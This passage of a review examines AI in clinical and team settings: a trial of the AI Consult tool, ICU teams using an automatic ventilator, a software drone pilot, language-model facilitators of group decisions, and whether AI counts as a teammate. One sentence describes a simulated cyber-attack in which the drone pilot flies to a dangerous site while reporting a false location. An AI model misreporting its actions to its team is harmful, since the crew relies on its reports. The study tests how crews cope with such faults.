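Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham statement. The child with diarrhoea would probably have got better with or without the metronidazole, so removing it would not have prevented a treatment failure.

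Better care could make the results look worse. In the 2025 study, 7.9 percent of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suspect that patients were more satisfied when they got the medicines they expected. A patient who goes home without an unnecessary antibiotic may be more likely to return a few days later with the same cough, and the trial could count that visit as a treatment failure.

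Fourteen days is also too short to show some benefits, since finding a heart defect or treating anaemia may help a child years later. But a longer trial would show such benefits only if the AI led clinicians to detect more conditions like these, and there was no sign that it did so for high blood pressure.

Another possibility is that the advice would have helped if clinicians had followed it. The trial added no incentives to use AI Consult, whereas Penda had pushed hard for its use during the 2025 study. The difference between the groups may also have been small because clinicians in the control group had already learned from the AI. The on-request version had been available for more than a year, and the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended. A computer error also briefly gave some of the control group access to the tool.

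Finally, AI Consult may do patients little or no good in the first two weeks. The raw failure rates were almost the same, and the higher ratings of the records may overstate how much care improved. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, so there may have been fewer serious mistakes left to catch than in an ordinary clinic. The trial can't distinguish a small benefit from none, but a small benefit seems somewhat more likely because the adjusted estimate favours the AI and some alerts clearly corrected real mistakes.

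Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model might not help much by itself, since most of the red-alert advice in the trial was already sound and clinicians fully followed it in only a fifth of cases. A more useful trial might give AI Consult to every clinician and randomly assign some clinics to the coaching and personal feedback that Penda used in 2025. If more clinicians then followed the advice and their patients still did no better, ignored alerts would be a much less plausible explanation.

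## Simulated teams in which an AI holds a role

In most of the AI studies so far, one clinician decided what to do with one program's advice. Operating rooms and cockpits hold several people, and an AI that helps each of them separately may not improve how they share information. Researchers have begun to test this in simulations. In the better intensive-care teams, people tended to voice doubts after consulting an automatic ventilator. Drone crews with a software pilot scored about as well as crews of beginners but kept one another less well informed. When language models steered a group's discussion, people shared more information, but only one of two experiments found that the groups then made better decisions.

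### What a study of one person and one AI misses

Suppose a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a ward nurse have to decide whether to operate today or postpone. All three know that the patient has fasted and that the operating room is free, which are two reasons to go ahead. Each also knows one reason to wait that the others don't. The nurse knows the patient has a slight fever, the anaesthetist knows the blood bank is short of the patient's blood type, and the surgeon knows intensive care has no free bed. If every fact counts equally, each of them sees two reasons to operate and one to wait, even though together they have three reasons to wait and two to operate.

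Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Giving each person an excellent AI adviser would not solve it. If all three separately typed in what they knew, each would get a recommendation to operate, and they might take the agreement as confirmation. In a study of one clinician and one AI, each recommendation would count as sensible because it fits the facts the clinician supplied.

Groups handle hidden profiles badly because people spend more time discussing facts everyone knows than facts only one of them knows. Team experiments can therefore record things a study of one person can't, such as who tells what to whom, whether they do so before anyone asks, and whether people talk to each other differently once an AI has joined.

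Some researchers also study transactive memory, which means knowing who knows what. In the invented bowel operation, the surgeon could have called the ward to ask about blood thinners, but didn't know that a nurse there had important information. When an AI joins the team, people need to know what information it holds and when to consult it.

### Intensive-care teams with an automatic ventilator

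In *Human-AI teaming*, Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023) observed 180 doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital, in 45 teams of four, as they treated a simulated patient. Depending on the scenario, the patient had a heart attack, several serious injuries with a collapsed lung, or septic shock. The AI was a ventilator that automatically adjusted the patient's breathing support, a job that doctors and nurses used to do. It could not hold a conversation, so somebody had to look at it and tell the others what it showed. Everyone had worked with it for at least six months.

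The researchers coded 9,850 events from the recordings. They noted when someone got information from the ventilator or from a colleague, when someone proposed a new explanation for the patient's condition, and when someone spoke up to contradict what the team was saying or doing. Then they checked which events directly followed which. In the table, a figure above 1.96 means the second event followed the first significantly more often than expected by chance, and a figure below −1.96 means it did so significantly less often.

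| First event, then next event | 22 higher-performing teams | 23 lower-performing teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information from the ventilator, then a new explanation | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Information from the ventilator, then speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Information from a colleague, then a new explanation | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Information from a colleague, then speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

The better teams were more likely to use what they learned from the ventilator, though they did not consult it significantly more often than the others. Part of the reason may be that a nurse finds it easier to say that the ventilator shows a problem than to say that a senior doctor has the diagnosis wrong. The junior surgeon in the invented operation might have spoken up if there had been a reading to point to. But Bienefeld and colleagues worry that people could start to hide behind the technology and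 keep quiet about equally good doubts of their own.

The study was observational, so it can't show that consulting the ventilator made anyone speak up, or that speaking up made the teams better. Good teams may make better use of any information. The scenarios could also have produced some of the pattern, since a ventilator reveals more about a collapsed lung than about a heart attack, and teams may have found one case easier than another.

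The evidence for a difference between better and worse teams is also weaker for new explanations than for speaking up. A result can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two groups do not differ significantly. By a rough calculation from the figures in the table, the gap in speaking up is too large to be due to chance, but the gap in new explanations could be.

The negative figures for colleagues may result from the method, which counts only the very next event. After one question to a colleague, the next event is often another question, so the figures don't necessarily mean that asking a human discouraged thought.

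### A software pilot in a drone crew

The ventilator had a narrow job and did not communicate with the team. Researchers in Arizona gave a program a larger role, as one of three members of a crew that flies a simulated drone. The crew must photograph a series of targets in 40-minute missions, and it communicates by typing in a chat window. For each target, the navigator tells the pilot where to go and what speed and altitude limits apply. The pilot and the photographer agree on settings that suit the camera, and the photographer tells the other two whether the picture is good. If any of these messages comes late, the drone may reach the target before the crew is ready.

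*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) compared three kinds of three-person crew, with ten crews of each kind. In the first, the pilot was a program that imitated human memory and reasoning. It had a vocabulary of 58,000 words but still misunderstood a lot of ordinary English, so its teammates had to follow a template when they wrote to it. In the second, the pilot was a student new to the task. In the third, the pilot was a researcher who followed a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right moment. Students filled the other two roles in every crew.

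| Average result | Software pilot | Beginner | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Crew's efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates per mission | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Crews with a software pilot did not differ significantly in mission score from crews with a beginner pilot, and Cooke and colleagues describe their performance as comparable. With ten crews of each kind, this is only weak evidence that they were equally good. The software was clearly worse than a beginner at the pilot's job, and its crews took longer to get a good photograph.

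The mission scores also overstate how well the software pilot performed. In four missions it stopped communicating altogether, even when its colleagues wrote to it correctly and on time. The researchers treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. That makes sense for studying how the crews coordinated when the software worked, but anyone deciding whether to use such a pilot would want to count the missions in which it failed.

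The expert pilot's crews did best on every measure, probably in large part because of how they shared information. Crew members can push information by sending it before anyone asks, or leave others to pull it by asking. Crews with the software pilot pushed the fewest status updates and had to repeat requests most often. In both kinds of all-human crew, people asked about one another's status less as the missions went on. With a beginner as pilot, these questions fell from about 14 per mission to 7, which suggests people had begun to supply answers in advance. Crews with the software pilot asked only five or six per mission from the start, and the number did not fall.

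These are totals for whole crews, so they don't show how much of the silence came from the program. Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) explain in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* that the program could state its own needs but did not anticipate what its colleagues needed or when. They think its passivity also spread to the people through entrainment, the tendency of crew members to match one another's rhythm of communication.

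People's beliefs about the pilot may matter too. In an earlier experiment, the researchers told half of 20 crews that their pilot was software, when it was another student out of sight. Those crews liked the pilot more and reported a lighter workload, but they planned less and photographed targets less efficiently. Afterwards, 90 percent of their members said they had suspected that the pilot was human. Cooke and colleagues think the wording of the question led many of them to say so, but if the suspicion was real, the experiment is a poor test of how believing that a teammate is software affects a crew.

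Entrainment can also help a crew. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021), Johnson, Demir and colleagues gave 30 crews one of three kinds of training, with a researcher posing as the software pilot. In one kind, the pilot sent and requested information unusually early during a single practice mission. Crews trained this way later shared more information relative to the number of requests, photographed targets faster and recovered from more of the pilot's failures. Another kind lowered people's expectations of the pilot and encouraged them to persist when it failed. Their trust then held up better over time, but they performed no better than crews with ordinary training.

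Demir and colleagues also describe 20 crews that flew ten missions with a person imitating the software pilot, while the researchers introduced faults. Over time, the crews got better at dealing with faulty displays and worse at dealing with the pilot's misunderstandings. In the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly to a dangerous site while reporting a different location, and most crews coped badly. A false report is harder to notice than a blank display because somebody has to check it against another source.

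Today's language models would process the chat easily, so the template and the repeated requests are weak evidence about current systems. Those systems could still fail to anticipate what teammates need. Even a model that answers every question perfectly will leave the photographer waiting if its designers have not set it up to announce a change of speed.

### Language models that steer a discussion

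Recent experiments have had language models chair discussions, a job that requires no expert knowledge of the subject. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three strangers used an online chat to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each person saw six facts about each candidate, four that everyone saw and two that nobody else did. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each person's own facts pointed to a different candidate. People earned a bonus only if all three chose correctly.

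Two thirds of the groups had help from GPT-5. After each new message, the model scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for a neglected candidate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it wrote a message of that kind. The system discarded the message if someone had typed something in the meantime. In some groups everyone saw these messages, while in others each person had a private facilitator. The model had access to the candidates' ratings only through the chat, so it could not simply steer people to the answer.

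All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without the AI (32.6 percent) and in 26 of 46 groups with the shared facilitator (56.5 percent). The same number succeeded among the 46 groups with private facilitators. The odds of success were 2.69 times as high with either kind of facilitator as without the AI (95 percent interval, 1.15 to 6.28). The benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

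It is less clear whether the groups succeeded by pooling what they knew. Of the six private facts about the best candidate, groups mentioned 1.7 on average without the AI, 2.3 with the shared facilitator and 1.9 with private facilitators. Only the increase to 2.3 was statistically significant, yet both kinds of facilitator raised success equally. Facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously. A group counted as a failure if two people chose correctly and one did not, so some of the gain may have come from getting the last person to agree. In a hospital, that could be harmful if the last person is the one thinking about the patient's blood thinner.

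*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for an imaginary sporting event, also with a hidden profile. Groups had no facilitator, a single message asking them to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o increased information sharing, mainly by drawing in the least active members. But neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly affected the final choice.

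Córdova and colleagues used a newer model and smaller groups, and their facilitator also argued against early favourites. Any of these differences, or chance, could explain why the results differed. Together the experiments give fairly good evidence that a language model can get quiet people to contribute, and mixed evidence that this leads to better decisions. In the larger study, a human facilitator didn't improve results, which suggests that facilitation of any kind was unlikely to help much with that task.

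There is still little clinical evidence of this sort. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a pilot trial, randomly assigned teams drawn from 41 students to do a trauma simulation with or without a language model. Confidence generally rose, but more in the teams without the model. Confidence is a poor measure of skill, and students who felt less sure of themselves after working with an AI may have judged their abilities more accurately. To find out whether a model helps a trauma team, researchers would have to score how the team treats the patient, as Bienefeld and colleagues did.

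### Teammate or tool?

Some researchers object to calling any of these systems a teammate, but the word has influential supporters in medicine. AHRQ's *Reimagining Healthcare Teams* (2023) proposes a patient-clinician-AI triad, in which all three exchange information to reach a diagnosis. Its example is Ms Hopkins, 72, whose smart watch warned her three times in a month about an abnormal heart rhythm. She felt well and didn't trust the watch, so she told nobody until her yearly check-up, where a heart tracing was normal. Her sister has atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that can come and go, and Ms Hopkins wants to know whether she herself needs more tests.

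The watch may hold the most useful evidence the doctor and patient have, and they have to decide together how much weight to give it. Thinking of the watch as part of the team draws attention to this. But a watch that sent its recordings to the clinic would solve much of the problem without being considered a team member. AHRQ concedes that the structure and function of such triads remain undefined.

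The surgical proposals are more ambitious. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts that AI will follow an operation, anticipate the next step and prompt members of the team, and that robots will hand over instruments. It expects surgeons to do more supervising and scrub nurses to oversee the robots that assist them. It also notes that developers have trained surgical models on too few cases, often only dozens, for the models to work reliably elsewhere.

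Opponents argue that the word "collaborator" misdescribes a machine. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, point out that we normally think of collaborators as having similar status, each able to act on their own intentions. They suggest that respect for human dignity may require a sharp distinction between real and false peers. Sarkar (2023) adds that calling an AI a collaborator takes credit away from the people whose labour went into it.

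*Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) describes a more practical objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who thinks the metaphor leads designers to imitate people when they should exploit what computers do differently. The designers of the drone pilot, for example, put great effort into making it chat like a person, but much of what the photographer needed was the drone's speed and altitude, which a shared display could have shown continuously.

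Defenders of the word "teammate" reply that a machine can be one without being human-like. It is harder to settle whether a machine can share a goal. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) uses a standard definition of a team, in which members share goals, have assigned roles and depend on one another's work. The AI drone pilot had a role, and the others depended on it. But Demir and colleagues say that it had very little understanding of the team's overall task, so it arguably did not share the crew's goal.

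The two sides are closer on responsibility. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* accepts that AI can't be entirely responsible for decisions, and the surgical proposals still hold a human, usually the surgeon, ultimately responsible for the patient. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), which is about military systems, suggests a middle position in which people are handlers of AI. A handler accepts that the system can carry out a process by itself and may behave unpredictably, but remains responsible for using it with judgement and care.

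The tool view is right about responsibility, and Shneiderman's design advice is sound. The case for team language is that it encourages designers and hospitals to ask who needs the AI's information and when, which people tend to overlook when they think about one user and one screen. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which compares people's reactions to AI described as a teammate, a support or a tool, says that the use of team language has outpaced the evidence on it.

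### What the dispute changes in practice

An AI teammate, unlike most tools, may speak before anyone consults it. Penda's clinicians often failed to consult their AI when a case looked familiar, which is a good reason to let some systems interrupt. Designers then have to decide how often the system should interrupt and who should hear it. Córdova and colleagues used practice conversations to tune the threshold at which their model spoke, so that it neither interrupted useful exchanges nor ignored a silent member. In their experiment, private messages worked as well as public ones, but people preferred the public ones. In an operating room, privately warning the surgeon about a missed antibiotic would spare the anaesthetist embarrassment, but the anaesthetist, who has to give the drug, would not get the warning.

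Michigan's nurses had the power to stop the work, but an AI could be allowed to interrupt without that power. For example, a hospital could let an AI announce that nobody has recorded an antibiotic and let the people present decide whether to delay the incision.

Agreeing that people are answerable also doesn't settle which person is. The surgical proposals warn that giving the whole team the AI's information could weaken the surgeon's authority and create confusion about who is in charge. If the AI announces that the patient is losing more blood than expected, the surgeon and the anaesthetist might each leave the response to the other, as they did with the blood order in the invented operation. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams* (Hsu, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) says that final accountability stays with clinicians and asks for clear rules on who is responsible. One such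 rule would name the person who must respond to each kind of alert.

Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, propose briefing teams before a simulation on the AI's role, what it covers and where it is known to fail. They also want staff to practise asking for information that only the AI holds, and overriding its wrong advice. The article reports no experiment. The drone-crew training comes closest to testing these proposals, and it suggests that warning people about an AI's limits may steady their trust without improving their work. In that training, practising with a pilot that shared information early helped more than the warning.

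Shaikh and Eppich suggest that the team use a debriefing to discuss how it responded when the AI was wrong, and whether it used or ignored what the AI contributed. People can act on that discussion the next day, but the AI may not be able to, because developers normally freeze a medical AI once it is certified and in clinical use, as Bienefeld and colleagues noted in 2023. The AI could therefore repeat a mistake the team had already discussed, unless someone was responsible for reporting it to the people who maintain the system.
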